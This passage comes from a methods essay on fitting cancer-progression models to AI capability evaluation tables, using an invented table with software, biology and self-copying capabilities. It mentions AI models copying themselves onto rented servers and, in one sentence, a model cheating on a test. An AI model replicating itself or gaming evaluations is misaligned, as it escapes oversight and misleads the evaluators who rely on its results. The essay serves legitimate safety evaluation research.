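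A subtler bias arises when a capability affects whether anyone tests the model. Suppose that skill at coding and skill at biology are unrelated, and that of 100 models, 25 have neither, 25 have only coding, 25 have only biology and 25 have both. If testers ignore the models with neither, every tested model that can't code is good at biology, but only half of those that can code are. Being able to code would then seem to make a model less likely to be good at biology.

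*Overcoming Observation Bias for Cancer Progression Modeling* (Schill, Klever and colleagues, 2024) illustrates observation bias with an old study of hospital patients. Diabetes increases the risk of gallbladder inflammation, but the two seemed to occur together less often than expected among these patients. Either disease could bring a patient to hospital, so patients without one were more likely to have the other. Tumour data have the same bias because some mutations make a tumour grow or cause symptoms, which makes doctors more likely to find it.

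To correct for this, Schill and colleagues treat the discovery of a tumour as one more event in the model. Each mutation has a basic rate, which the mutations already present can raise or lower. Mutations can also change the rate of discovery. This rate is 1 for a tumour with no mutations, and each mutation *j* multiplies it by a factor Ω*j*, so a tumour with mutations 1 and 3 has a discovery rate of Ω1 × Ω3. Discovery stops the process, because the dataset records only the mutations present at that moment.

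They applied this correction to data on twelve genes from 2,269 colon cancer patients. The traditional path has mutations in *APC*, *KRAS* and *TP53*, in that order. For tumours with exactly these three mutations, the uncorrected model gave that order a probability of 6.8%. Its most likely order was *TP53*, *APC*, *KRAS*, at 38.3%. In the corrected model, a *TP53* mutation made discovery of the tumour 17 times as fast. The traditional order became the most likely, at 31.2%, and the order that had been most likely fell to 10.1%. Doctors often found a tumour soon after a *TP53* mutation occurred, so the mutation often appeared with few others, which the uncorrected model wrongly counted as evidence that it came early.

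The data alone can't show that the correction is right. Schill and colleagues prove that for every model in which mutations affect discovery, another model without such effects produces exactly the same profiles. They choose the model with fewer effects. The corrected model was only slightly better than the uncorrected one at predicting tumours it had not been fitted to, so the main reasons to prefer it are its simplicity and its agreement with what biologists already believed about colon cancer.

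An AI researcher would have an advantage here because testers can say why they chose a model, but their reasons may not fit this correction. Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston point out that in other simulations, a tumour's size determines whether doctors find it, and mutations affect detection only by changing that size. Testers probably choose AI models in a similar way, for their general strength or their developer's prominence rather than for one capability. Schill and colleagues mention an older type of statistical model that may suit AI better, in which the chance of discovery depends only on the total number of events.

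### The example table

The following table is constructed, and its results are invented. It contains twenty snapshots and three capabilities, each of which resembles something that AISI tests:

- S is completing software tasks that would take a human expert an hour.
- B is troubleshooting laboratory experiments better than experts.
- R is copying itself onto rented computers in a controlled test.

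The testers fixed a cut-off for each capability in advance, and the table has no unknown cells. For simplicity, we treat the snapshots as unrelated to one another.

| Profile | Snapshots | S | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SB | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SR | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SBR | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Snapshots with the capability | 20 in all | 15 | 9 | 6 |

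In this example table, S is the most common capability and R is the rarest. R never appears without S, as we would expect if S were a prerequisite for R. But a model may need to do long software tasks to copy itself. The two columns would then overlap, and part of the order would come from how the capabilities are defined. One snapshot has B without S, and two have R without B. These three snapshots could be real exceptions to a chain from S to B to R, or the testers could have missed a capability in each.

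## Fitting an oncogenetic tree step by step

Fitting an oncogenetic tree to the example table takes only arithmetic. The researcher counts how often each capability appears and how often each pair appears together, uses these counts to score every possible parent of every capability, and picks the tree with the highest total score. This section follows the description of Desper and colleagues' procedure in *Oncogenetic Trees*, by Szabo, Boucher and Pappas.

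### Counting capabilities and pairs

Let p(i) be the share of snapshots with capability i, and p(ij) the share with both i and j. In the example table, p(S) = 0.75 for software tasks, p(B) = 0.45 for laboratory troubleshooting, and p(R) = 0.30 for self-copying. The joint shares are p(SB) = 0.40 (eight snapshots), p(SR) = 0.30 (six), and p(BR) = 0.20 (four).

The tree also needs a root, a starting point that stands for the state with no events. Every snapshot began in that state, so p(root) is 1, and the share of snapshots with both the root and a capability equals the share with the capability.

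The method uses no other numbers to build the tree. It ignores how often all three capabilities occur together, so two tables with different profiles can produce the same tree.

The researcher should first drop any capability that appears in every snapshot or in none. If two capabilities always appear together, *Inferring tree causal models of cancer progression with probability raising* (Olde Loohuis, Caravagna and colleagues, 2013) suggests merging them into one event.

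### Scoring each possible parent

An arrow from a parent to its child is called an edge. The weight of the edge from i to j is:

w(i→j) = log p(ij) − log(p(i) + p(j)) − log p(j)

The formula is easier to understand as the logarithm of two factors multiplied together, which is how Olde Loohuis and colleagues write it:

w(i→j) = log [ p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)) × p(ij) / (p(i) p(j)) ]

The factor p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)) is larger for more common parents. It exceeds one half when i is more common than j, on the reasoning that a more common event probably happened earlier. The factor p(ij) / (p(i) p(j)) divides how often the two events occur together by how often they would if they were unrelated, so it is 1 for unrelated events and higher for events that tend to occur together. Because the weights are logarithms, adding them up over a tree amounts to multiplying these scores.

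For the edge from S to B, the first factor is 0.75 / 1.20, or 0.625. The second is 0.40 / 0.3375, or 1.185. Their product is 0.741, and its natural logarithm is −0.300. The table gives the weights of all nine possible edges.

| Parent | Weight into S | Weight into B | Weight into R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | −0.560 | −0.372 | −0.262 |
| S | – | −0.300 | −0.049 |
| B | −0.811 | – | −0.118 |
| R | −0.965 | −0.523 | – |

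S has the highest weight as a parent of R, although B is more closely associated with R. B and R occur together 1.48 times as often as they would by chance, compared with 1.33 times for S and R. S has the higher weight because it is much more common than B. A harder software test, which fewer snapshots would have passed, could therefore have changed this part of the tree.

The formula also determines when a capability should attach directly to the root. With a little algebra, i is a better parent for j than the root is exactly when

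p(ij) / p(j) > p(i) + p(j) − p(ij).

The left side is the share of snapshots with j that also have i. The right side is the share of all snapshots that have i, j or both. S is present in eight of the nine snapshots with B, or 89%, while 80% of all snapshots have S or B, so S beats the root. If two capabilities are independent, the left side should be close to p(i), which is smaller than the right side. The root therefore wins in a large enough table, though i can beat it by chance in a small or unrepresentative one.

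### Choosing the tree

Each capability must have exactly one parent, and every path must lead back to the root. Three capabilities can form 16 such trees, but ten can form more than two billion, so a program must find the best tree without checking them all.

In the example table, taking the highest weight in each column is enough to find the best tree. The root is the parent of S, and S is the parent of both B and R. This tree has a total weight of −0.909. The chain from S to B to R comes next at −0.978, and a tree in which B attaches to the root instead of to S scores −0.980.

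Taking the best parent for each capability doesn't always produce a tree, because two capabilities can be each other's best parent. Suppose that 40 of 100 snapshots have capability X, 30 have Y and 24 have both. The best parent for Y is X, with a weight of 0.134. The best parent for X is Y, with a weight of −0.154, compared with −0.336 for the root. X and Y would then form a loop with no connection to the root.

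Edmonds (1967), in *Optimum Branchings*, solved this problem for any set of weights. His algorithm works as follows:

1. For each event, choose the incoming edge with the highest weight. If there are no loops, stop.
2. If some edges form a loop, treat the whole loop as a single event.
3. An edge that enters the loop from outside will replace one of the loop's own edges, so subtract the weight of the edge it would replace. (Edmonds also adds a constant, which is the same for every edge entering the loop.)
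4. Choose the best incoming edges again, and repeat until no loops remain.
5. Expand each loop, dropping the edge that the new one replaced.

The algorithm can break the cycle between X and Y in two ways. Replacing the edge from Y to X with one from the root to X would lower the total weight by 0.182. Replacing the edge from X to Y with one from the root to Y would lower it by 0.396. The algorithm makes the first change because it loses less weight, which gives a path from the root to X to Y.

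A simpler approach would be to keep adding the heaviest remaining edge that doesn't break the rules. This works when edges have no direction, but Edmonds notes that it can fail when they do. He also notes that the best set of edges may be empty if no weight is positive, because adding an edge then never raises the total. All nine weights in the example table are negative, so the researcher must require a tree that includes every capability. One way is to add the same large constant to every weight. Every complete tree has the same number of edges, so this doesn't change which of them is best.

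Szabo and colleagues give a shorter procedure for oncogenetic trees. It starts with the rarest event and finds its best parent among the root and the other events that don't yet have a parent. It then does the same for the next rarest event, and so on. Here it would make S the parent of R, then S the parent of B, and finally the root the parent of S, which gives the same tree. Loops can't form, because an event that already has a parent can't be chosen as a parent.

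### When the procedure finds the true tree

If a tree generated the data and the frequencies are exact, the procedure will recover that tree under one condition, given in *Reconstruction of Oncogenetic Trees* (Chou, 2011). Two events i and j on separate branches from the root must not occur together too often. Specifically, the inequality above must be reversed, so that among samples with j, the share that also have i is smaller than the share of all samples that have i or j.

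General progress in AI could easily break this condition. Suppose the 100 snapshots in the example above came from two generations of models. The 50 older models have neither capability, while 80% of the 50 newer ones have X and 60% have Y, independently of each other. The counts would still be 40 with X, 30 with Y and 24 with both. The procedure would still make X the parent of Y, and more snapshots of the same kind would only make this mistake look more certain.

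Tumours have the same problem when doctors find them at different ages, because an older tumour has had more time to gain each mutation. Szabo and colleagues describe a timed version of the tree, in which each edge has a rate and each tumour has its own observation time.

### What the fitted tree predicts

The probability of an edge is the share of snapshots with the parent that also have the child. Of the 20 snapshots, 15 have S, so the edge from the root to S has a probability of 0.75. Eight of those 15 also have B and six have R, so the edge from S to B has a probability of 0.53 and the edge from S to R has a probability of 0.40.

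These figures describe the mix of models in the table. The 0.40 doesn't mean that a model with S has a 40% chance of gaining R next. If the researcher added ten recent snapshots that had all three capabilities, the figure would rise to 0.64 without any change in how models develop.

We find the probability of a profile by multiplying the probabilities of the edges that led to its events by the probabilities that the other available events did not occur. In the profile SR, S and R occurred but B did not, so its probability is 0.75 × 0.40 × 7/15 = 0.14, and we expect it in 2.8 of 20 snapshots. The next table compares these predictions with the observed counts and with the counts expected if the three capabilities were unrelated.

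| Profile | Observed | Tree | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| S | 5 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| SB | 4 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| SR | 2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| BR | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| SBR | 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The tree's predicted count is within one snapshot of the observed count in every row. The tree does better than the unrelated model mainly on snapshots with no capabilities and those with all three. As the example of X and Y showed, a mixture of weak and strong models could also produce that pattern. For SB and SR, the tree and the unrelated model make almost the same predictions.

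### The snapshot that the tree forbids

One snapshot has B without S. In the fitted tree, B can occur only after S, so the tree, taken literally, assigns a probability of zero to this profile and therefore to the whole observed table.

In 2002 Szabo and Boucher introduced an error model for such cases. As Szabo and colleagues describe it, events first occur according to the tree, and each is then measured separately. The measurement misses an event that is present with probability ε−, and records an event that is absent with probability ε+. Every profile then has some chance of appearing.

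Suppose that testers miss a capability 10% of the time and wrongly record one 2% of the time. If we keep the edge probabilities above, we should expect 0.56 of 20 snapshots to show B alone, and the chance of at least one such snapshot is 43%, so the odd row is no surprise. With these rates, there is a 76% chance that the snapshot really had S and B and the testers missed S, and a 17% chance that it had none of the three capabilities and the testers wrongly recorded B. The testers could check by rerunning the software test on that snapshot with better tools.

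But Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston note that the error model's false positives include events that really did occur without their parent in the tree, as well as measurement errors. If the snapshot had learned biology without learning long software tasks, the model would count its B as a false positive, even though the test result was correct. A researcher who wants to know whether B requires S can't dismiss that snapshot as an error.

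A fit to real tumours shows how large this category can be. In *Using the Oncotree Package*, Szabo, Boucher and Pappas fitted a tree to seven chromosomal changes in 87 ovarian tumours. They estimated a 2.7% rate of missed events and a 21% rate of false positives. Laboratory mistakes are unlikely to explain all of the false positives, so many of the changes probably occurred outside the tree's order.

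The *Oncotree* program builds the tree first and then estimates the error rates. According to its manual, Szabo and Pappas (2023), *Estimating Oncogenetic Trees*, the program chooses the rates that bring the predicted frequency of each event closest to the observed one. Three capabilities provide only three frequencies, which are too few to estimate two error rates. Users can also set the rates themselves. AI testers could estimate them by retesting some snapshots with much more effort, which is rarely possible with tumours.

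A single pair of error rates still fits AI evaluations poorly, because testers probably miss some capabilities more often than others. In *A Global Structural EM Algorithm for a Model of Cancer Progression*, Tofigh, Sjölund and colleagues allow each event to have its own rates. Their model gives every event a hidden true state as well as an observed one, so it can distinguish an event that occurred without its parent from one that a test wrongly detected. But the full version has four parameters for each edge, or twelve for a tree with three capabilities, which is too many to estimate reliably from twenty snapshots. In simulations, an existing program for ordinary oncogenetic trees also outperformed their algorithm when the trees and the error rates were small.

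### How little twenty snapshots prove

All six snapshots with R also have S, which looks like strong evidence that R depends on S. But 15 of the 20 snapshots have S anyway. If the two capabilities were unrelated, the chance that the six snapshots with R would all fall among those 15 is

15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17 × 11/16 × 10/15 = 0.13.

So if S and R were unrelated, a table this size would show the same perfect pattern about one time in eight. The evidence for the edge from S to B is weaker. Eight of the nine snapshots with B also have S, and the chance of at least eight is 0.22 if the two are unrelated. Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

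More rows would help if they came from unrelated models. With 40 such snapshots in the same proportions, the two probabilities would fall to 0.015 and 0.07.

A single wrong entry among the 60 in the table can also change the tree. Suppose better tools reveal B in one of the two snapshots that had only S and R. The weight of the edge from B to R rises from −0.118 to 0.041, which is higher than the −0.049 for the edge from S to R, and the tree becomes a chain from S to B to R. Suppose instead that one of the four snapshots with only S and B had cheated on the software test and did not really have S. The weight of the edge from S to B falls to −0.391, below the −0.372 for the edge from the root, so B no longer depends on S.

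Real datasets are larger, but their trees can be unstable too. Szabo and colleagues randomly resampled the 87 ovarian tumours 1,000 times and got the original tree only 98 times.

Simulations give some idea of how many samples are needed to fit a tree accurately. Olde Loohuis and colleagues generated data from random trees with 20 events and counted the changes needed to turn each fitted tree into the true one. With 50 samples and no errors in the data, trees fitted with the method of Desper and colleagues needed about 13 changes on average. With 250 samples, they still needed about six. A tree with three events is much easier to recover, but a useful table of dangerous capabilities would probably need more than three columns.

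In a harder test, Diaz-Uriarte (2015, *Identifying restrictions in the order of accumulation of mutations during tumor progression*) simulated growing tumours whose mutations had to follow a known order, then tried to recover that order from samples of 100, 200 or 1,000 tumours. Oncogenetic trees did best overall, ahead of two methods that allow an event to have several parents. Accuracy depended heavily on whether he sampled tumours at different stages or only at the end. Even his smallest datasets had five times as many rows as the example table.

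### CAPRESE, another way to score edges

Olde Loohuis and colleagues kept the tree but changed the score. Their method, CAPRESE, builds on the philosopher Patrick Suppes's account of causation, in which one event is a possible cause of another if it comes earlier and makes the other more likely. The table has no dates, so CAPRESE treats the more common event as the earlier one, as Desper and colleagues did.

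The main part of the score measures how much a parent a raises the probability of a child b:

α = [P(b | a) − P(b | not a)] / [P(b | a) + P(b | not a)]

It runs from −1, when the two never occur together, through 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when b never occurs without a. In a chain of three events, both earlier events would score 1 as parents of the last, so α can't tell which one is the direct parent. CAPRESE therefore adds a second measure that depends on how often the two occur together:

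β = [p(ab) − p(a)p(b)] / [p(ab) + p(a)p(b)]

The final score is (1 − λ)α + λβ, where the weight λ sets the balance between the two measures. In simulations, a λ close to 0 worked best for data without errors, and one half worked best for data with errors. A final check attaches an event to the root if its link to every possible parent is too weak.

With λ at one half, S scores 0.57 as a parent of R, and B scores 0.31. S scores 0.27 as a parent of B, which is enough to pass the final check. CAPRESE therefore produces the same tree as before. It is also less sensitive to one of the changes described above. If better tools revealed B in one of the two SR snapshots, S would still be the parent of R, with a score of 0.57 against B's 0.46.

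S scores high as a parent of R because R never occurs without it, but only five snapshots lack S. If one of the SR snapshots turned out not to have S, the score would fall from 0.57 to 0.23, and B would replace S as R's parent. CAPRESE can't make up for the shortage of snapshots without S.

In the simulations by Olde Loohuis and colleagues, CAPRESE needed fewer samples than the older method to get close to the true tree. With 50 samples, CAPRESE's tree was about six changes away from the true one, while the older method's was 13 away. With 250 samples, CAPRESE recovered the tree almost perfectly. Because they generated these data from trees, the results don't show how well CAPRESE works when no tree is correct.

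The two methods assign different parents to one of the seven changes in the 87 ovarian tumours, a loss on the short arm of chromosome 8. This loss was present in 37 of the 61 tumours with a gain on the long arm of that chromosome, and in only four of the 26 without that gain. It was also present in 32 of the 46 tumours with a loss on chromosome 5, and in nine of the 41 without. Both associations are strong, but a tree can include only one of them. The formula of Desper and colleagues gives the loss on chromosome 5 a slightly higher weight (−0.248) than the gain on chromosome 8 (−0.262), which makes the loss on chromosome 5 the parent. CAPRESE makes the gain on chromosome 8 the parent.

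## Choosing a model when a tree is too simple

An oncogenetic tree allows each event only one parent, so the trees for the ovarian tumours had to leave out one of two strong associations. Capabilities may have more complicated relationships too. To copy itself onto a rented server, a model may need to be able to both rent the server and install itself there. To pay for the server, it may need only one of several ways of making money. Programming skill may help a model learn to troubleshoot experiments without being necessary. Other accumulation models can represent these relationships, but some need far more data than a tree.

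### When a capability needs several others

In a conjunctive Bayesian network (CBN), an event can have several parents, and all of them must occur before it can. Beerenwinkel and Sullivant (2007), in *Markov Models for Accumulating Mutations*, introduced a version with waiting times. If C needs both A and B, the time at which C occurs is

T(C) = max(T(A), T(B)) + U

The maximum is the time when the later parent occurs. U is a further random wait, exponentially distributed with rate λ(C) and mean 1/λ(C). Each event has one rate, so a network of ten events has ten rates.

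Suppose successive versions of a model take a year on average to learn to rent a server (A) and six months to learn to install themselves on one (B). Learning to copy themselves (C) takes another six months once they meet the requirements for it. C then arrives after 18 months on average if it needs only A, and after 20 if it needs both A and B.

The rates also give the probability that a particular capability comes next, which a tree doesn't. If a model meets the requirements for two capabilities it lacks, and their rates are 2 and 1, it has a two-thirds chance of gaining the one with the higher rate first. The table has no dates, so the program has to assume something about when testers took their snapshots. This makes the ratio of two rates more meaningful than either rate expressed in months.

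A tree's probabilities depend on how many recent snapshots the table contains. According to *A structural causal framework for interventions on evolutionary accumulation models* (Diaz-Uriarte, Ríos-Arroyo and Johnston, 2026), the rates in a CBN don't depend on the timing of the samples in this way. This is useful for AI, where the mix of old and new models in a table is largely accidental, but the advantage depends on a reasonable assumption about timing.

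A weakness of CBNs is that fitting them tends to add requirements even when the evidence is weak. Beerenwinkel and Sullivant prove that if researchers know exactly when each event occurred, the most likely network contains every requirement that no observation contradicts. Fitting a CBN to a table of profiles creates a similar bias. In the example table, requiring software skill (S) before self-copying (R) makes the results about eight times as likely, although the pattern could well be due to chance.

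### When any one of several is enough

In a disjunctive Bayesian network, an event can occur if at least one of its parents is present. The program OncoBN fits such networks without modeling waiting times. If at least one parent of an event C is present, C is present with probability θ(C), and otherwise C is absent. OncoBN can also require all parents to be present, but Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston point out that it must apply the same rule to every event.

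In a version with waiting times, the minimum replaces the maximum:

T(C) = min(T(A), T(B)) + U

With the invented figures above, C would arrive after 10 months on average instead of 20, so a safety team that mistook "either" for "both" would expect twice as much warning as it would get.

The table shows which profiles each rule allows when A and B have no requirements of their own. Under the rule in the last column, C needs exactly one of A and B.

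| Profile | C needs A | C needs both | Either is enough | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, A, B or AB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | No | No |
| AC | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| BC | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ABC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only snapshots with C and just one of its possible parents can distinguish "both" from "either". Such snapshots may be scarce in AI, because a model strong enough to have C will often have A and B as well. Suppose either parent is enough for C, but 80% of the models with C have both. There is then a 26% chance that six snapshots with C would all have both parents, in which case the table would wrongly support "both".

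The example table can't settle the similar question of whether R needs S specifically or needs either S or laboratory troubleshooting (B). Two snapshots have R and S without B, so unless those results are wrong, R doesn't need both. The best-fitting θ is 6/15 if R needs S and 6/16 if it needs either one, and the results are only 1.6 times as likely if R needs S. Making them 20 times as likely would take about 120 unrelated snapshots in the same proportions.

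### When exactly one is allowed

Hidden extended Suppes–Bayes causal networks (H-ESBCN) can combine all three rules in one network. One event may need all of its parents, another at least one, and another exactly one, but each event has only one rule for all its parents. As in a CBN, each event has a waiting time and one rate.

The "exactly one" rule restricts only the later event, C. As the table shows, a model can have both A and B as long as it doesn't have C, so the rule can't express that A and B exclude each other.

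Under the exclusive-or rule, C can occur only if exactly one of its parents, A or B, has occurred. Diaz-Uriarte, Ríos-Arroyo and Johnston show that once C has occurred, the rate of the missing parent falls to zero, because gaining it would produce the forbidden profile ABC. This makes little sense for capabilities. Suppose developers teach a model to consult a specialist system only if it is good at programming or biology but not both, because a model that is good at both needs no help. The network would then imply that a programming model that had learned to consult the specialist could never learn biology. A researcher with a table of capabilities should normally switch the exclusive-or rule off.

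### When one capability only makes another likelier

In a mutual hazard network (MHN), no event strictly requires another. Each event has a base rate, and each event already present multiplies it by a factor. For a model that already has S and B, the rate of gaining R is

rate(R) = Θ(R) × Θ(R, S) × Θ(R, B)

A factor above 1 means the earlier event promotes the later one, and a factor below 1 means it inhibits the later one. For example, R might have a base rate of 0.1, which S multiplies by 8 and B multiplies by 1.25. An AI model with neither S nor B then gains R at a rate of 0.1, one with only S at 0.8, and one with both at 1.0. The colon cancer model that Schill and colleagues corrected for observation bias was a network of this kind.

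Factors don't have to be symmetrical. Programming may greatly speed up self-copying, while self-copying does nothing for programming.

An MHN gives every profile some probability, so it can fit the snapshot with B alone without an error model. It treats the snapshot as a case in which B came first. That is correct if S was really absent, but if the testers missed S, the network will underestimate how much S helps B. This is a serious drawback for AI evaluations, in which failures are less reliable than passes.

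An MHN can closely approximate a strict requirement that both parents occur before an event. If the event's base rate is 0.0001 and each parent multiplies it by 100, the rate is 0.01 after one parent and 1 after both. An MHN can't approximate "either parent is enough" in the same way. With a base rate of 0.01 and the same factors, the rate is correctly 1 after one parent, but it rises to 100 after both when it should stay at 1.

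### Transitions between whole profiles

HyperTraPS, the method behind the studies of malaria, tool use and online courses, uses the same factors as an MHN but originally did not model the timing of events. It multiplies the factors to get a weight for each event that a subject lacks, then divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get the probability that the event comes next. If a model with S has a weight of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for R, the probability that it gains B next is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 60%.

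*HyperTraPS* (Greenbury, Barahona and Johnston, 2019) lets the researcher choose how complex the weights are. In the simplest version, all events are equally likely, so there is nothing to estimate. The next version gives each event its own weight, regardless of which other events are present, and the third adds a factor for each pair of events. The program can then drop parameters that do little to improve the fit.

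*HyperTraPS-CT* (Aga, Brun and colleagues, 2024) added waiting times and let combinations of events have their own effects. For instance, finding software flaws and writing long programs might each add little to a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, but add a lot together. An extra factor for a pair of events can also fix the failure above. If having both parents multiplies the rate by a further 0.01, the rate stays at 1 instead of rising to 100.

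HyperHMM, a faster alternative introduced by Moen and Johnston (2022), estimates a separate probability for every step from one profile to another instead of using factors. An AI model can gain each of L capabilities from any of the 2^(L−1) profiles that lack it, so there are L × 2^(L−1) possible steps. That is 12 steps for three capabilities and 5,120 for ten. Since the probabilities of the steps out of each profile must add up to one, 4,097 of the 5,120 can vary freely.

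This freedom lets HyperHMM represent almost any pattern, but many of its estimates may not be based on any data. Even in the small example table, no snapshot has only R or only B and R, and five of the 12 steps lead into or out of those two profiles.

### What the models demand of the data

The next table gives the number of rates, probabilities or factors in each model when there are ten capabilities. It leaves out error rates.

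| Model | Relationships it can represent | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Oncogenetic tree | One parent needed | 10 |
| CBN | All parents needed | 10 |
| OncoBN | All needed throughout, or any one throughout | 10 |
| H-ESBCN | All, any one or exactly one | 10 |
| MHN, or HyperTraPS with pairs | Each event promotes or inhibits each other event | 100 |
| HyperHMM | Any combination affects any event | 5,120 |

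AISI had studied roughly 30 systems by late 2025. A table of 30 systems and ten capabilities would have 300 entries from which to estimate 100 factors in an MHN or thousands of steps in HyperHMM. The snapshots could cover at most 30 of the 1,024 possible profiles.

The networks with ten parameters are less simple than they look, because the program must also choose each event's parents. With three capabilities, a CBN adds only three structures to the 16 possible trees, one for each capability that might need both of the others. With ten capabilities, there are about 6.6 trillion possible CBNs, thousands of times the number of trees. Many of them will fit a small table about equally well.

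A model doesn't need separate evidence for every parameter. MHN programs usually add a penalty that pulls each factor towards 1 unless the data clearly support another value. In Greenbury and colleagues' tests with artificial data, HyperTraPS broadly recovered a single path through 16 events from ten samples, and recovered it almost perfectly from 50. With two opposite paths, 20 samples gave useful information. But these were easy cases, because the samples came evenly from every stage and followed the paths exactly. AI models probably don't follow such neat paths, and their test results contain errors.

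Results on real tumours are less encouraging. In *Every which way?*, Diaz-Uriarte and Vasallo (2019) took the form of CBN that had done best in their simulations and fitted it to 22 cancer datasets. The model's predictions of the paths that tumours take were unreliable for most datasets, and became less reliable as the number of events grew.

*Quantifying uncertainty of predictions from cancer progression models* (Hu, Pfahler and colleagues, 2026) fitted MHNs with twelve genes to the 2,269 colon tumours that Schill and colleagues had used and to 3,662 lung tumours. Each model has 144 base rates and factors, so there were about 16 colon tumours or 25 lung tumours for each one. Many estimates were stable, but for some colon patients at intermediate risk of a particular mutation, the 90% range for that risk was more than 55 percentage points wide. With a common type of penalty, it was unclear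 even whether some mutations raised or lowered the rates of others.

At the same ratio, an MHN of ten capabilities would need about 1,600 to 2,500 unrelated snapshots. These figures reflect the data that the cancer researchers happened to have, so fewer may be enough, but a table of 30 still falls far short.

### Mutual exclusivity

Two events are mutually exclusive when they occur together less often than they would by chance, and completely exclusive when they never occur together. *Modeling Mutual Exclusivity of Cancer Mutations* (Szczurek and Beerenwinkel, 2014) describes this pattern, which cancer researchers often find among genes in the same pathway. The usual explanation is that once one mutation has disrupted the pathway and helped the cell multiply, a second gives the cell little further advantage, so cells with both seldom take over the tumour.

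Some methods use this pattern to group genes. *Simultaneous Identification of Multiple Driver Pathways in Cancer* (Leiserson, Blokh and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm that searches for sets of genes in which most tumours have a mutation but few have more than one. *ToMExO* (Neyshabouri and Lagergren, 2022) places such groups in a tree, which shows the order of the groups as well as of individual genes.

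There is no such general reason for capabilities to exclude each other. A model that can already get computing power by passing an identity check may gain little from finding a provider that doesn't check. But nothing removes the models that learn both, and the training that teaches one may well teach the other. Two skills that serve the same purpose will therefore probably occur together more often than chance predicts, whereas these methods detect groups that occur together less often. Researchers who want to group capabilities should group them by what they achieve.

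If a capability table does show exclusion, the most likely explanation may be a mixture of specialised models. Suppose 100 models specialise in programming and 100 in science. Of the programming models, 90% are good at software and 10% at biology, and the science models have the reverse percentages. Within each group, the two skills are unrelated, so nine models in each group have both. Across all 200 models, half are good at software and half at biology, so we would expect 50 to have both if the skills were unrelated, but only 18 do. An MHN fitted to this table would probably show each skill inhibiting the other, although neither has any effect on the other.

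The remedy is to compare models within each group, or to fit a separate tree to each. If the groups are unknown, a program can fit a mixture of trees. But Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston warn that a mixture may also fit well when a single process is too complicated for one tree, so a good fit doesn't prove that the groups exist.

General progress can have the opposite effect and hide real exclusion. Jang and Hwang (2026), in *Interpreting Mutation Co-Occurrence in Cancer Genomics Under Biological Context*, give an invented example with two groups of 100 tumours, which could just as well be new and old AI models:

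| | Both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models | 61 | 19 | 19 | 1 |
| Old models | 1 | 19 | 19 | 61 |
| All models | 62 | 38 | 38 | 62 |

If the two capabilities were unrelated, we would expect 64 new models and 4 old models to have both. Only 61 new models and 1 old model do, so the capabilities occur together less often than expected by chance in each group. But when the groups are combined, 62 models have both, compared with 50 expected by chance, so the capabilities seem to promote each other.

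Testing habits can also produce exclusion. If testers stop once a model has found one way to get computing power, and someone records the untried ways as absent, no model will seem to have two. Developers can also produce exclusion by removing one capability and leaving another. Jang and Hwang stress that the cause can't be inferred from the pattern alone, and this applies at least as much to AI, where the usual biological explanation is missing.

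### Choosing by question and sample size

A reasonable rule is to start with the question, pick the simplest model that can represent each possible answer, and then reduce the number of capabilities until there are enough snapshots to tell the answers apart. The table below gives rough dataset sizes. Its first two rows come from the example table, and the others assume 16 snapshots per free parameter, as in the colon cancer data.

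| Question | Model | Unrelated snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Does R need S? | Tree or CBN | 40 |
| Does R need S, or is either S or B enough? | OncoBN or H-ESBCN | 120 |
| Do combinations of capabilities matter, among four? | HyperHMM | 270 |
| How do five capabilities affect one another? | MHN, or HyperTraPS with pairs | 400 |
| How do ten capabilities affect one another? | MHN, or HyperTraPS with pairs | 1,600 |

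A sample of thirty systems, many of them related, falls just short of the first row. For now, a researcher should compare two or three specific requirements for one important capability instead of letting a program search for a network of ten capabilities. Diaz-Uriarte and Herrera-Nieto's software can help with planning because it can generate artificial tables from one model and fit another model to them. This would show how often a table of 30 snapshots leads to the wrong answer.

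Some questions are about prevention, such as what models would be able to do if developers blocked self-copying (R). Diaz-Uriarte and colleagues model a blocked event by setting its rate to zero and leaving the other rates alone. They consider this easier to justify for a CBN or an MHN than for a tree or OncoBN, whose probabilities partly reflect when the samples were taken. Simply deleting the snapshots that have R would be misleading. In the example table, it would reduce the share with S from 75% to 64%, although blocking R wouldn't take S away from any model.

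When two models fit about equally well, the researcher should report both and say which profile would distinguish them. In the example table, that profile has B and R but not S. A single confirmed case would rule out the claim that self-copying needs software skill, and testers could look for one among AI models that specialise in biology.

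## Models that share ancestors and results pooled across labs

Accumulation models need many unrelated snapshots, but most AI models have close relatives. A company usually trains one large base model and releases several versions of it, each with different further training. Other developers release their own versions of base models they can download. These related models form a lineage, and counting each one as independent evidence makes an inferred order look more certain than it is.

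Combining several models in one row causes a different error. If one company's best model is good at cyber attacks and another's is good at biology, a row that records the best results from any company will show both capabilities, although no model has both. An order inferred from such pooled profiles may not describe how any model developed.

### Eight descendants against one

Johnston illustrates the first error with two invented lineages. Feature 1 appeared first in one lineage, which has eight descendants in the data, and feature 4 appeared first in the other, which has only one. An accumulation model that treats the nine observations as independent makes the first path about eight times as likely as the second. When Johnston reconstructed the ancestors, each path had one representative, so the two got equal weight.

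If events are rare and irreversible, we infer that an ancestor had an event if all its descendants have it, and lacked it otherwise. Suppose three releases of one base model have the profiles S, SB and SR, where S is long software tasks, B is laboratory troubleshooting and R is self-copying, as in the example table. By this rule, the base model had only S. The lineage then counts as one gain of S instead of three, followed by a gain of B in one release and of R in another.

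Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston explain that HyperTraPS and HyperHMM can use this information because they work with steps from one profile to another. Both methods treat an unrelated snapshot as a step from no events to its own profile. Related snapshots provide shorter steps, such as from S to SB.

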